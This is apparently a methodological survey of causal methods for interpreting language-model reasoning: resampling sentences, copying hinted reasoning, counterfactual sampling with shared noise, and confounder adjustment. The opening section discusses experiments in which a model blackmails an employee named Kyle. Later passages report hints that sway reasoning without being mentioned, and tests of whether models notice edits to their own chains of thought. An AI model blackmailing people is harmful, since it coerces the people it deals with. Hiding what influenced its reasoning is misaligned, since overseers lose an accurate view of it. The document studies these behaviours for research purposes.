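The effect on the final action is stronger evidence for using on-policy text. Off-policy sentences mostly left the rates of blackmail and whistleblowing almost unchanged, while resampled sentences lowered them much more, in some cases by 100 percent. The final action is also the more relevant measure, because a change of plan within 128 characters may only replace one way of pressuring Kyle with another.

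Even so, the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of being on-policy, because the researchers filtered the samples by meaning. Filtering affects what the sentence contains and where it can appear. The model is more likely to produce a sentence expressing doubt where there is something to doubt, and that sentence will suit its context. Filtering doesn't create a confounder outside the text, because the continuation depends only on the prefix, the chosen sentence and fresh random draws.

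In the published examples, one resampled sentence, "However, that's speculative", follows a far-fetched idea that Kyle's lover might have his passcode. The handwritten sentence, "Actually, I'm not sure about this", follows a plain fact from an email, that only Kyle can start the wipe. The resampled sentence gives the model a reason to drop an idea, but it is unclear what the handwritten one refers to. A fairer test would use only positions where resampling produces a suitable sentence, and insert a handwritten sentence there that expresses doubt about the same claim. Researchers should also report how often resampling produces no suitable sentence.

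Macar and colleagues gave an AI agent access to the model's token probabilities and had it write sentences, but these had less effect than resampled ones. This suggests that a sentence can pass the probability check for edited answers and still have less effect than one the model wrote at that point.

One possible explanation is that models recognize foreign text and disregard it. In *Can Reasoning Models Detect Changes to their Chains of Thought?*, Napa, Singh and colleagues (2026) tested four open models by altering half of the reasoning texts they saw. The models identified altered texts no better than chance without a warning, and usually only slightly better with one. They spotted changes to another model's reasoning about as well as changes to their own. When told that someone had inserted an irrelevant step, they found it in 42.5 to 89.5 percent of cases, but they almost never located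 a paraphrased or deleted step.

Some models from leading companies do better, at least with conversations. *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) tested 14 models on conversations in which some of the assistant's turns had been replaced with text from another source. The best, Claude Opus 4.6, would rank a replaced turn as more suspicious than an original one about 80 percent of the time. When the models were simply asked to continue the conversation, only Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 ever mentioned the replacement.

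These results make deliberate disregard a less likely explanation, but they don't refute the argument for on-policy text, because a model can respond differently to an edit without reporting it. The blackmail results also suggest that a sentence's fit with its context matters more than which model wrote it, since the models ignored their own sentences from other runs about as often as sentences from other models.

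### Moving reasoning written under a hint

Macar and colleagues also moved longer stretches of text between prompts. They gave DeepSeek-R1-Qwen-14B multiple-choice questions with or without a hint at a wrong answer, such as "A professor thinks the answer is (B)". The model answered each question 100 times in each condition. They kept 40 questions on which the model gave the hinted answer at least 10 percentage points more often with the hint than without it. For each question, they chose one piece of reasoning that reached the hinted answer without mentioning the hint.

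They cut this reasoning after its first sentence, placed the sentence after the same question without the hint, and sampled 100 continuations. They then did the same with the first two sentences, the first three, and so on. This resembles activation patching, except that it copies text from the source run and leaves the internal states for the model to recompute. The effect that passes through the first *i* sentences is

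share of hinted answers with no hint and *i* copied sentences − share with no hint and no copied sentences

The share usually rose gradually as the researchers copied more sentences, without a jump at any single sentence. Macar and colleagues call this "nudged reasoning". They think the hint slightly biases many choices, such as which fact to recall or whether to reconsider. The word "Wait", which often marks a change of mind, appeared 30 percent less often in reasoning written under a hint. The estimate leaves out any effect of the hint that doesn't pass through the text, because the new prompt omits the hint.

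The researchers copied only reasoning that reached the hinted answer, which probably makes the effect look larger. Reasoning that argues for an answer will lead a model towards it even without a hint, and the last sentences may state the answer outright. To estimate the average effect, the researchers would need to copy a random sample of the reasoning written under the hint, including reasoning that rejected the hint. A useful control would copy reasoning that reached the same wrong answer without a hint. If the hinted answer became just as common, the rise would be due to arguments for that answer in general, whether or not a hint prompted them.

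### Sentences that follow a decision already made

Résumé screening shows how resampling can separate a sentence's effect from its association with the outcome. Macar and colleagues asked Qwen3-8B whether to interview candidates for a mid-level IT job, and varied only whether the name suggested a man or a woman and a Black or a white candidate. They generated 500 pieces of reasoning for each résumé and name, and resampled once from each sentence. They then grouped similar sentences and calculated

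effect = average of [share of "yes" after the sentence − share of "yes" before it]

When the reasoning contained "Therefore, the answer is no", the model rejected the candidate 99 percent of the time, but the sentence itself had almost no effect because the earlier text had already determined the answer. The sentence "But the question is whether he should be interviewed" raised the share of "yes" answers by 7.5 percentage points for one résumé, perhaps because it led the model to distinguish an interview from a job offer.

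Effects of two or three points may be noise or depend on the particular context. The sentence "The candidate is John Smith" gives the model no new information, yet it lowered the share by 2.6 points for one résumé and raised it by 1.5 points for another.

Sentences favouring a candidate were somewhat more common for one group of names than for another, in line with the bias in the model's decisions (r = 0.25). In a separate regression, the sentences accounted for an average of 77.5 percent of the difference between Black women and white men. This is weaker causal evidence because the regression measured how sentences and decisions occurred together, without resampling.

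### Finding where a failed run went wrong

Shared prefixes can also help researchers find where to look in a long failed run. The researcher cuts the run at several points, samples continuations from each, and records how often they succeed. If the success rate falls from 60 percent to nearly zero between two points, something in between probably made the failure hard to reverse. *Inject a Turn, Not a Token* (2026) applied this method to Qwen3-4B's failed attempts at competition mathematics, sampling sixteen continuations from each of ten evenly spaced points per attempt. In the examples shown, continuations from early points often succeeded, but the success rate then dropped sharply and stayed low.

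*Dissecting Failure Dynamics in Large Language Model Reasoning* (2026) uses a looser test. It restarts the model from the last valid segment before an error and calls the failure recoverable if any continuation reaches the right answer. Some failures met this standard and others did not. The classification depends on the number of samples. If 5 percent of continuations would succeed, the failure has a 5 percent chance of being called recoverable with one sample and a 56 percent chance with 16.

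Sampling noise can also make a run look lost too early. If 10 percent of continuations from a point succeed, a sample of 8 will contain no successes 43 percent of the time. To address this, Subhnil, Belkhiter and colleagues (2026), in *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures*, count a run as lost at the first step where neither that point nor any later one has a success rate above 10 percent. They divide the reasoning into steps of at least 400 tokens and test roughly every second step with 8 continuations, adding a round of 16 at some points. For a 40-step run, the initial scan alone takes 176 continuations.

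This procedure separates three kinds of failure. In some runs, the model rarely succeeds even when it starts from the question alone. In others, it could still have recovered at every tested point. Only the remaining runs have a step at which the model loses its ability to recover. The first kind was the most common in both models tested and made up more than half of the failures. A search that always attributes failure to one step will therefore often pick a step that didn't cause it.

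Methods that need less compute have not yet replaced sampling. Subhnil and colleagues trained several probes to find the critical step from the model's internal states, and no single probe beat a rule that predicts a late step from the length of the run.

Another way to save computation is to use a successful run as a guide. *HPFA* (Zhu, Lai and colleagues, 2026) samples up to eight answers to a question until it has one success and one failure. It matches the steps the two runs share, then tests the steps where the failed run differs. Each test keeps the failed run's text up to that step, replaces the step with a corrected version, and lets the model continue. The test is causal because the text before the replaced step stays the same. After five rounds, the method produced a correct solution for 64.6 percent of failed runs on a set of mathematics problems, compared with 30.9 and 27.3 percent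 for two earlier methods.

A run may succeed after a step is replaced even if that step didn't cause the original failure. Zhu and colleagues define the root cause as the earliest step at which some replacement could turn the failure into a success. But they keep only questions that the model has answered correctly at least once, so replacing the first step might often be enough. Their search works backwards from the end, so the step it finds depends on the order and number of tests. Resampling from the same point without a correction would show how many runs recover by chance.

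In *CausalFlow*, Bonagiri, Borkar and colleagues (2026) test three proposed corrections for every step except the last. They repaired 555 of 1,299 failed runs (42.7 percent) for about $85 in total, or 15 cents per repair. The cost was low partly because, on three of their four sets of tasks, a language model predicted whether a correction would work, without a rerun. The researchers also showed the right answer to the model that wrote the corrections, but told it not to use the answer directly. Hiding the answer lowered the success rate of proposed corrections by 21 percentage points on one set of web-search questions, which suggests that some corrections there had revealed the answer. On the programming tasks, where the researchers ran the code, hiding the answer slightly raised the success rate.

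Testing every token takes far more compute. Bigelow and colleagues needed about a million tokens for each response they analysed, so it is usually more practical to do a coarse scan and then search more closely around the drop. Once researchers have found the branch, they can sample a successful and a failed continuation from the same prefix and patch between them at the first token that differs, before other differences build up.

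## Holding the sampling noise or the response text fixed

When a researcher patches a run and lets the model keep writing, the new text can differ from the original because the patch changed the model's probabilities or because the software made different random draws. Averaging over many continuations evens out the random differences, but it can't show how the patch would have changed one particular answer. Researchers can remove those differences by reusing the same draws, or by comparing the model's predictions on an existing text instead of having it write a new one.

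### Replaying the random draws

The Gumbel-max trick samples tokens in a way that keeps the randomness separate from the model's computation. For each token in the vocabulary, the software draws a random number from the Gumbel distribution and adds it to the token's logit. It then picks the token with the highest total. This selects each token with exactly its probability under the model.

Suppose the model has written "The Western Empire fell in 476." and can continue with one of three tokens. A patch then makes the model more confident. The totals below use log probabilities instead of logits, but the same token has the highest total either way.

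| Token | Noise | Probability before | Total before | Probability after | Total after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Gothic" | 0.20 | 60% | −0.31 | 80% | −0.02 |
| "Historians" | 1.10 | 30% | −0.10 | 15% | −0.80 |
| "Rome" | 0.40 | 10% | −1.90 | 5% | −2.60 |

The model picks "Historians" before the patch and "Gothic" after it. The noise is the same both times, so the patch alone caused the switch. A weaker patch that moved the probabilities to 62, 29 and 9 percent would have left "Historians" with the highest score, at −0.14 against −0.28.

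Fixing the sampling noise can't be used to compare the two answers about Rome directly. They came from the same model and the same prompt, so they differ only because of the random draws, and with the same draws they would be identical. Fixing the noise is useful when a researcher copies a state from the doubtful answer into the confident one. By reusing the confident answer's random draws, the researcher can attribute every changed word to the patch. However, the copied state may still carry information about length or the plague as well as doubt.

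A researcher who generates the text can save the state of the random number generator at each position, as Chatzi, Corvelo Benz and colleagues (2024), in *Counterfactual Token Generation in Large Language Models*, do. For a text whose noise nobody saved, Ravfogel, Svete and colleagues (2024), in *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation From Language Models*, infer noise that could have produced it. The observed token must have had the highest total, which rules out most possibilities. At each position, they

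1. draw the winning total from a Gumbel distribution shifted by log Σ exp(logit), which is 0 if the logits are log-probabilities;
2. draw a total for every other token from a Gumbel distribution shifted by that token's logit and cut off at the winning total;
3. subtract each token's logit from its total, which leaves the noise.

In the example, step 1 might give −0.10 for "Historians" and step 2 might give −0.31 for "Gothic", which would reproduce the noise in the table. Repeating the procedure gives other values that fit the observed text equally well, so there is a range of possible counterfactual texts, and a researcher should draw several.

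### Side effects of editing a model

Ravfogel and colleagues used inferred noise to check whether common ways of modifying a model change only what they are supposed to. One of these was MEMIT, which rewrites a chosen fact by adjusting some of the model's weights. They used it to edit GPT2-XL to place the Louvre in Rome instead of Paris and, in a separate copy, to place koalas in New Zealand instead of Australia. They also tested methods that steer internal states, and instruction tuning, which trains a model to follow instructions.

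For each modification, they gave the original model the first five words of 500 random Wikipedia sentences and had it generate up to 25 more tokens. They then inferred the sampling noise and replayed it in the modified model. Replaying it in the original model would reproduce each sentence exactly, so any difference comes from the modification. Few of these sentences had anything to do with museums or koalas, so a precise edit should have left almost all of them unchanged. MEMIT was the most precise method, yet the edit distance between the old and new sentences was 10 to 15 percent. After instruction tuning, LLaMA3-8b described one man, actually an academic, as a politician instead of a director of the US Securities and Exchange Commission.

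The Louvre edit also often failed to move the museum to Rome. Ravfogel and colleagues collected 75 sentences in which the original model mentioned both the Louvre and Paris. Of the counterfactual versions, 54.6 percent placed the museum in Rome and 45.4 percent still placed it in Paris.

Where the city did change, other details often changed with it. For example, a Louvre "established in Paris in 1308 by Bernard le Gendre" became one established in Rome in 1108 by Pope Hadrian. The additional changes may be side effects of the edit, but an unedited model would probably also name a different founder after reading "Rome". Ravfogel and colleagues mention both explanations. To test between them, a researcher could replace "Paris" with "Rome" in the original sentence and have the unedited model generate the rest with the same sampling noise. If the pope appears there too, the change of city is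 enough to explain the change of founder.

### Why data cannot settle the counterfactual

The counterfactual text depends on how the software uses probabilities to choose a token. One method gives each token a share of the range from 0 to 1 equal to its probability, then draws a single number and picks the token whose share contains it. If a patch changes the probabilities of "Gothic", "Historians" and "Rome" from 60, 30 and 10 percent to 10, 70 and 20 percent, their shares of the range change by the same amounts, so the same number can pick a different token.

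| Sampling method | Draws that give "Historians" before | Draws that give "Historians" after | Can "Historians" change? |
|---|---|---|---|
| One number, "Gothic" listed first | 0.6 to 0.9 | 0.1 to 0.8 | Yes, to "Rome", for draws above 0.8 |
| One number, "Historians" listed first | 0 to 0.3 | 0 to 0.7 | No |
| Gumbel-max | Highest total | Highest total | No |

With "Gothic" listed first, a third of the answers that began with "Historians" would switch to "Rome", even though the patch more than doubled the probability of "Historians". All three methods give the same probabilities as each other, both before and after the patch, so even a million answers sampled with the patch and a million without it would not show which answers would have switched.

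Gumbel-max avoids this odd switch because it has a property called counterfactual stability, which means a sampled token can be replaced only by one whose probability grew by a larger factor. In this example, the probability of "Historians" grew by a factor of 2.3 and that of "Rome" by a factor of 2. Ravfogel and colleagues also prove that if a sampler adds independent noise from one shared distribution to each token's logit and picks the highest total, only Gumbel noise reproduces the model's probabilities when there are more than two tokens. But a sampler doesn't have to add noise to the logits, and other stable methods exist.

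If the researcher knows which sampler produced the text, the correct noise model is a matter of fact. The default sampler in PyTorch, a widely used software library, is a form of Gumbel-max, according to *Evaluation of Large Language Models via Coupled Token Generation* (Corvelo Benz, Tsirtsis and colleagues, 2025). If the sampler is unknown, the noise model is an assumption, and a careful study would repeat the analysis with a different noise model.

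### How texts drift apart, and later uses of shared noise

Reusing the sampling noise doesn't keep the rest of the text the same. Chatzi and colleagues had Llama 3 8B write a story about a Captain Lyra who searches for a golden island. They then changed her name to Maeve in the first sentence and regenerated the rest with the same noise. The next sentence and the start of the one after it stayed the same, but then the stories diverged. In the original, Lyra reaches for treasure and loses everything, while in the new version Maeve wishes for her lost love and gets him back.

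The new name slightly changes the probabilities of later tokens, and eventually a different token is chosen where two were almost equally likely. From then on, the model is continuing a different text, which changes the probabilities further. The noise is also assigned by position, so if one version has an extra token, every later token is sampled with noise drawn for its neighbour. *Waste Not, Want Not* (2025) reduces this misalignment by carrying the noise forward from one position to the next and redrawing only the value for the token just chosen. For a patching study, the first changed token is the clearest evidence of what the patch did, because later changes also reflect the new text.

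Shared noise has other uses. Corvelo Benz and colleagues use it to compare models, which works because

variance of the difference with shared noise = variance with separate noise − 2 × covariance of the two scores

If the models tend to succeed and fail on the same draws, the covariance is positive, so the comparison needs fewer samples and the average difference stays the same. For two Llama models answering computer science questions, sharing noise cut the number of samples needed by 40 percent at one level of precision. The reduction reached 75 percent for very similar models and disappeared for very different ones. A patched model is often close to the unpatched one, so sharing noise could probably reduce the number of samples needed in patching studies too.

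McNichols, Scarlatos and colleagues (2026), in *Gumbel Machine*, infer sampling noise from student essays and reuse it when a model writes versions meant to earn a different score. Multiplying the noise by a larger factor keeps the new essay closer to the original. On one set of essays, agreement between the intended and estimated scores was 0.668, where 1 is perfect, compared with 0.103 to 0.327 for three other methods. The new essays were less similar to the originals than those from another method (0.391 against 0.498). McNichols and colleagues also trained their model to follow the scoring rubric, which probably explains much of the gain in agreement. The students' essays didn't come from a sampler, so the inferred noise only helps keep the texts alike and doesn't show what a student would have written.

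### Scoring one response under two prompts

A fixed-response comparison removes sampling from the measurement. The researcher feeds the model the same response after two different prompts and compares the model's predictions at each token. The response has the same length, wording and facts in both runs, so any difference in the predictions comes from the prompt. Positions within the response are also easy to match, because the thirtieth token, for example, is the same in both runs.

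*Interpreting Model Reasoning Through Behavioral Counterfactuals* (Im, Oldfield et al., 2026) used this design to study how a user's opinion affects a model's reasoning. The researchers showed two models online posts about moral conflicts and asked whether each poster was in the wrong. In one version of the prompt, the user also suggested that the poster was in the wrong.

| | Gemma-4-E4B-it | DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B |
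|---|---|---|
| Accuracy without the suggestion | 76.2% | 72.3% |
| Accuracy with the suggestion | 72.6% | 62.5% |
| Responses that mention the suggestion | 4 of 500 | 113 of 500 |

The last row may undercount mentions, because the researchers found them by searching for keywords and then reading the matches. Even so, the suggestion often seems to have influenced the models without appearing in their reasoning.

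For each post, the models wrote one response with the suggestion and one without it. Im and colleagues scored both responses under both prompts and measured the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the two prompts' predictions at each token. Using both responses is sensible because a response written under one prompt may be somewhat off-policy under the other.

They then trained an edit module, a small network inserted about halfway through the model. At each position, it reads the state h and adds a correction:

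h′ = h + F(h)

Training adjusts F so that the model, given one prompt, makes the predictions it would make given the other. The module handles both directions, adding the suggestion's effect or removing it. It needs no rule for matching the tokens of the two prompts, because the training compares only predictions along the shared response. Recovery here is the share of the divergence that the edits remove:

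KL recovery = 1 − (average divergence with the edits ÷ average divergence without them)

In the DeepSeek model, this module reached a recovery of 47.8 percent. A module trained to reproduce the other prompt's activations matched them more closely but reached only 20.4 percent. In Gemma, matching activations could give a negative recovery, meaning the predictions ended up further from the goal than with no edits. Later layers may depend on a few directions in the state, which a copy can get wrong even when it is close overall.

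The module that matched predictions could edit every position, while the module that matched activations edited only the final question and the response, so the comparison was not quite even. The post comes before the suggestion in the prompt, so the suggestion can't change the model's activations on the post, and editing those activations can't correspond to anything the suggestion does inside the model. The 47.8 percent therefore measures how well the module that matched predictions can imitate the suggestion's effect, possibly by a different mechanism.

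Im and colleagues therefore used the module to generate hypotheses, which they tested in the unmodified model. They estimated how much each edit contributed and checked the estimates by removing edits one at a time. For the typical response, the rank correlation between an edit's estimated contribution and the effect of removing it was 0.58 in Gemma and 0.68 in DeepSeek. These figures come from the five edits with the largest estimates and five random ones. The correlation was lower in a small check that covered every token.

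Many of the largest contributions came from the words of the final question and from filler tokens, such as line breaks, indentation and punctuation. In one response about a passenger who complained of a flight delay, an edit at a single indent imitated removing the suggestion and made the model more likely to write that the passenger had been treated "unfairly".

In the final test, Im and colleagues used ordinary activation patching, copying the model's own activations at the question and filler tokens from one prompt's run to the other's. This recovered 16.2 percent of the KL divergence in Gemma and 19.3 percent in DeepSeek. Patching only the filler tokens recovered 11.4 percent in Gemma, and patching only the question recovered 11.3 percent in DeepSeek. Patching the chosen positions recovered 2.3 to 8.1 times as much as patching the same number of random positions. This is good evidence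 that the chosen positions carry part of the suggestion's influence, though the comparison is fair only if the random positions also come after the suggestion. More than 80 percent of the divergence remained, so most of the influence doesn't depend on these positions alone.

The study covers one kind of question and one suggestion. Its design also needs two prompts, but the answers about Rome all came from the same one. A researcher could score the confident answer with and without an instruction to be cautious, but this would show how the instruction works, and the model may produce doubt differently without one.

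### What a fixed response leaves out

Holding the response fixed excludes any effect that works by changing what the model writes. Suppose an instruction to be cautious raises the chance that an answer about Rome opens with "Perhaps" instead of "Clearly" from 10 to 90 percent. Answers that open with "Perhaps" end inconclusively 80 percent of the time, compared with 10 percent for those that open with "Clearly." The instruction has no other effect.

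When the model writes freely, the share of inconclusive endings is

- with the instruction: 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 73 percent
- without the instruction: 0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 17 percent

The total effect is 56 percentage points. In a fixed response of 200 tokens, the model predicts the ending with the opening word already in place, so the instruction has no effect on that prediction. The predictions differ only at the first token, where the divergence is 1.76, which averages to less than 0.01 over the 200 tokens. A plot of the divergence at each token would show the difference at the opening, but not how much the ending depends on that word.

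The same gap limits what Im and colleagues' patches can explain. The suggestion lowered the DeepSeek model's accuracy by 9.8 points when the model wrote its own reasoning. The patches recovered 19.3 percent of the divergence along fixed responses, but they may account for a different share of the lost accuracy. A researcher can measure the part of an effect that passes through the text by copying the text between prompts, as Macar and colleagues did with reasoning written under a hint.

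Chatzi and colleagues measured direct and total effects in one experiment. Llama 3 8B invented 114 people, listing each person's sex, then several other attributes, including occupation, and then income. The researchers changed the sex and reused the same sampling noise. To measure the direct effect on income, they kept the attributes between sex and income fixed. To measure the total effect, they let the model regenerate those attributes too. In both cases, most men's incomes stayed the same or fell when the researchers changed their sex to female, and most women's stayed the same or rose when their sex was changed to male. The total effect varied more from person to person. In the original data, men and women had the same median income, so comparing the medians would have suggested no effect.

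### The same text in two models

Researchers can also hold the text fixed and change the model. They run two versions of a model, usually from before and after additional training, on identical text and copy activations from one to the other. Every token has an exact counterpart, but the two models differ in everything the training changed.

Chaudhury (2025), in *Alignment Is Localized*, patched activations between Llama-3.2-1B and its instruction-tuned version, one layer at a time, using 80 pairs of responses in which people had preferred one and rejected the other. Patching in the tuned model's activations made the base model favour the preferred responses more, especially at the middle layers. Chaudhury concludes that alignment with human preferences is localized in those layers. But instruction tuning also teaches a model to answer questions, follow a format and adopt a style, and any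 of these could make the preferred responses more likely. Layer 8 stood out in a supporting regression, but its coefficient was negative, so larger changes at that layer were associated with smaller gains.

Zhou (2026), in *Same Targets, Different Computation*, uses such pairs to test whether the changes that training made to a model's late layers work on their own or depend on changes it made earlier in the model. Zhou splits each model into early and late layers and runs all four combinations of base and tuned halves. The score, taken at the first point where the two models disagree, is the logit of the tuned model's preferred token minus the logit of the base model's. Across five pairs of base and instruction-tuned models, switching from base to tuned late layers raised the score by 0.76 when the early layers were from the base model and by 2.44 when they were from the tuned model. The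 1.68 difference measures how much the late layers rely on the earlier changes.

This figure ranged from −0.54 to 2.20 across seven models that different developers had trained from the same base. Zhou doesn't attribute the range to any one cause, because the models differ in their training data, objectives, history and size of update.

To isolate one cause, Zhou trained models in minimal pairs. Both models in a pair saw the same problems and target responses, but one saw ordinary instructions for the answer format and the other saw made-up codes. In the models trained on codes, the late layers relied more on the earlier changes, by 5.56 logits for Qwen3-4B and 4.18 for Llama-3.1-8B. The difference was positive in all six pairs of training runs, ranging from 2.1 to 9.5 logits. The result concerns the model's choice of a single token, so it doesn't show how the difference would affect a whole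 answer.

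## Adjusting for differences across many natural outputs

The two answers about Rome differ in both doubt and length, so comparing them cannot show how much of the effect comes from each. A collection of several hundred answers usually contains exceptions, such as short doubtful answers and long confident ones, which allow a researcher to estimate the effect of doubt at a given length.

Suppose a researcher samples 200 answers about Rome. From each one, the researcher copies the state at the last token into the last position of a single confident target answer. The model then writes one more sentence, and the researcher records whether that sentence leaves the cause of the fall open. Because the target never changes, any systematic difference in the results must come from the source answers. The researcher labels each source for doubt and length, with these invented results:

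| Source answer | Number of answers | Patches followed by an open-ended sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Confident, short | 80 | 10% |
| Doubtful, short | 20 | 20% |
| Confident, long | 20 | 40% |
| Doubtful, long | 80 | 60% |

Patches from doubtful answers led to an open-ended sentence 52 percent of the time, compared with 16 percent for confident answers, a raw difference of 36 percentage points. But the difference is only 10 points among short answers and 20 among long ones. The raw difference is larger than either because most doubtful answers are long, most confident ones are short, and patches from long answers lead to open-ended sentences more often whether or not the answers express doubt.

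### Matching, regression and weighting

Matching pairs each doubtful answer with a confident answer of the same length. The 20 short pairs differ by 10 points on average and the 80 long pairs by 20, so the overall average difference is 18 points. This is the effect of doubt among answers with the same mix of lengths as the doubtful ones. Matching each confident answer to a doubtful one instead gives 12 points, because most confident answers are short. The average effect over all 200 answers is 15 points.

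Regression fits an equation to the same data:

percentage of open-ended sentences = 9 + 15 × doubt + 35 × length

Doubt is 1 for a doubtful answer and 0 for a confident one, and length is 1 for a long answer and 0 for a short one. The equation assumes doubt adds the same amount at both lengths, which is false here. It still gives the right average effect because the two length groups are the same size and have equally uneven splits between doubtful and confident answers. Adding a doubt × length term would recover the separate effects of 10 and 20 points.

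Weighting gives more influence to answers whose label is unusual for their length. A fifth of the short answers are doubtful, so each of those counts five times. Four-fifths of the long answers are doubtful, so each of those counts 1.25 times. Weighting the confident answers the same way makes both groups half short and half long. The weighted averages are 40 percent for doubtful answers and 25 percent for confident ones, a difference of 15 points.

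The adjusted difference is less precise than the raw one because it relies heavily on the 40 exceptions. Its 95 percent margin of error is about 15 points, compared with about 12 for the raw difference. With 200 answers, the researcher could barely distinguish the adjusted difference from zero.

Besides overlap, adjustment needs two assumptions that Feder, Keith and colleagues describe in *Causal Inference in Natural Language Processing* (2022). The first is that the researcher has measured every confounder. If doubtful answers mention the plague more often than confident ones of equal length, the 15 points may include an effect of mentioning the plague. The second is consistency, which fails if a single label covers versions of a feature that have different effects. For example, "may have caused" and "historians disagree" both count as doubt, but a patch from one might have a larger effect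 than a patch from the other.

### Choosing what to adjust for

A good control is a feature that could plausibly affect the outcome and is common enough to noticeably change the raw difference. If a detail appears in two of the 100 doubtful answers and in no confident ones, it can change that difference by at most 2 points. A feature that predicts doubt but has no effect on the outcome is a poor control, because adjusting for it removes no bias and leaves fewer comparable answers.

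Researchers who want to measure a feature's total effect should never adjust for a consequence of that feature, because holding the consequence constant hides any effect that works through it, as it does with a fixed response. For example, if a doubtful opening matters only because it leads the model to list rival causes, it will appear to have no effect among answers that all list them.

Adjusting for a consequence can also create an effect where none exists. Suppose a random draw decides whether an answer opens with doubt, and half of the answers with each opening have an academic style, which the researcher hasn't measured. The model lists rival causes if the answer has a doubtful opening, an academic style, or both. After the patch, the closing sentence is open-ended in 50 percent of academic answers and 10 percent of others, whatever the opening. But among answers that list rival causes,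 the rate is 30 percent for those with doubtful openings and 50 percent for the rest, so adjusting for the list makes doubtful openings appear to reduce open-ended closings.

| Answers compared | Doubtful opening | Confident opening | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 30% | 30% | 0 |
| Only those that list rival causes | 30% | 50% | −20 |

Doubt now appears to make open-ended sentences less common because the adjustment has confounded doubt with style. Answers that open confidently and then give rival causes are all academic, whereas half of the answers that open with doubt are academic.

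By this standard, length is a questionable control in the table of 200 answers. Expressing doubt takes words, and if doubt made some answers longer, the 15 points leave out part of its total effect. Nothing written before the first doubtful sentence can be a consequence of that sentence, so a researcher could adjust for the number of causes named up to that point, and count them up to a comparable point in confident answers. This is only a partial solution, because the model's internal state may have made doubt more likely before any appeared in the text.

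Some researchers want to measure a narrower effect, the effect of doubt with the rest of the answer held fixed. This requires holding the list of rival causes fixed, even if doubt produced it. As the academic answers show, this works only if the researcher also measures whatever else influences both the list and the outcome.

### How much of the text to describe

The answers also differ in tone, vocabulary and facts, and a researcher has to decide how much of this to adjust for. *Isolated Causal Effects of Natural Language* (Lin, Morency and Ben-Michael, 2025) divides a text into the feature under study and everything else, which it calls the "non-focal language". A feature's natural effect includes whatever usually accompanies the feature, as the raw 36 points do. Its isolated effect compares texts with and without the feature after giving both groups the same mix of non-focal language.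 The 15 and 18 points are both estimates of an isolated effect, the first using the mix of lengths in all the answers and the second using the mix in the doubtful ones.

No analysis can include every property of a text, so researchers use a simplified description. It might be a count of words in certain categories or an embedding, here a vector that a language model computes to summarize a whole text. Anything that the description leaves out can bias the estimate, a problem known as omitted-variable bias. Lin and colleagues combine regression and weighting in one estimator, which needs only one of the two to be correct. They then adapt a general result that limits the remaining bias:

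|estimate − true effect| ≤ σ × ν × C_Y × C_D

- σ² measures fidelity. It is the average squared error when a model predicts the outcome from the feature and the description.
- ν² measures overlap. It is the average squared weight.
- C_Y and C_D measure how much the omitted features would help to explain the outcome and the weights. The researcher has to choose plausible values for them.

Smaller values of σ² and ν² make the estimate more robust to omitted features. For the 200 answers, with each outcome coded as 0 or 1, σ² is 0.172 and ν² is 6.25. Dividing the estimate of 0.15 by σν gives what Lin and colleagues call the robustness value, 0.145. Omitted features could reverse the sign of the estimate only if C_Y × C_D exceeded this value. If only one short answer in 100 were doubtful and only one long answer in 100 were confident, each of those two answers would get a weight of 100, ν² would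 rise to 101, and the robustness value would fall to 0.037.

A richer description of the answers usually captures more confounders but reduces the overlap between doubtful and confident answers. An embedding may capture tone well enough to predict the closing sentence, but it then also encodes whether the answer is doubtful. In the extreme case, each description occurs only with doubtful answers or only with confident ones, so no doubtful answer has a confident one to be compared with.

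Lin and colleagues first tested this on Amazon reviews. They generated the number of "helpful" votes from ten categories of words, so they knew the true effect of each category. As they increased the number of controls from two to nine, the estimates moved closer to the true effects. Fidelity improved, overlap worsened slightly, and the robustness value rose. This confirms that the method works when the controls are the right ones, as they were guaranteed to be here because the researchers generated the votes from the same categories.

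In their second test, Lin and colleagues used Reddit posts by people taking one of two weight-loss drugs, semaglutide or tirzepatide. The outcome was whether the writer had lost more than 5 percent of their starting weight, and a clinical trial provided the benchmark. The descriptions of the text ranged from word categories to several embeddings. Almost all the estimates favoured tirzepatide, as the trial did, but every 95 percent confidence interval included both the trial's result and zero. One embedding, MPNet, had far worse overlap than the other descriptions. Compressing it to 200 dimensions improved its overlap, kept its fidelity similar and moved its estimate into the trial's confidence interval.

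For one of the best descriptions, the estimate kept the same sign even when omitted information mattered as much as the drug names, body weights and words such as "loss". This robustness to omitted variables doesn't reduce the sampling error. A study of patched outputs should report both, since an estimate can be robust and still be too noisy to use.

Tierney, Katta and colleagues (2025) give more direct evidence in *A Design-based Solution for Causal Inference with Text* that a powerful language model can make adjustment worse. They studied intellectual humility in political arguments, which is close to doubt because it includes admitting uncertainty. One group of people wrote arguments, a second group edited each argument to add or remove humility without changing anything else, and a third group rated the results. One edit changed "I know that guns are weapons of murder" to a belief that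 they "can be". Comparing each original with its edits gave a trustworthy estimate of humility's effect.

Tierney and colleagues created confounded data by selecting texts according to how respectful they were. In a harder test, they also shifted the ratings to match. They ran several adjustment methods on 100 versions of these data. In the harder test, weighting by simple word counts consistently came close to the true effect, but regression on the same counts did not. Two methods that adjusted with language models failed on every outcome. One repeatedly found no effect, and the other gave estimates close to the unadjusted difference.

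The researchers blame much of this on poor overlap, which arises because humility is part of the text that the language models summarize. In every version of the data, the second method estimated at least one text's probability of being humble as exactly 0 or 1, so that text's weight could not be calculated. Still, simple word counts had an advantage here because respectfulness probably shows up in individual words. They would do worse with a confounder that depends on context, such as irony.

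A patching study could use the same design. If a researcher can cleanly edit even 50 of the 200 answers, they can use those edited pairs to check the adjustment. If the adjusted estimate for those 50 answers differs from the estimate from the edited pairs, the adjusted estimate is probably wrong for the other 150 too.

### Taking the feature out of the controls

Another approach starts with a rich description of each text and removes the information about the feature of interest. Imai and Nakamura's *Causal Representation Learning with Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2025) takes this description from the internal state of the model that generated the text. The full state can't serve as a control because it determines whether the text has the feature, which leaves no overlap. Imai and Nakamura therefore train a neural network to compress the state into a smaller set of numbers that help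 predict the outcome once the feature is known. They then estimate how likely each text is to have the feature from those numbers alone.

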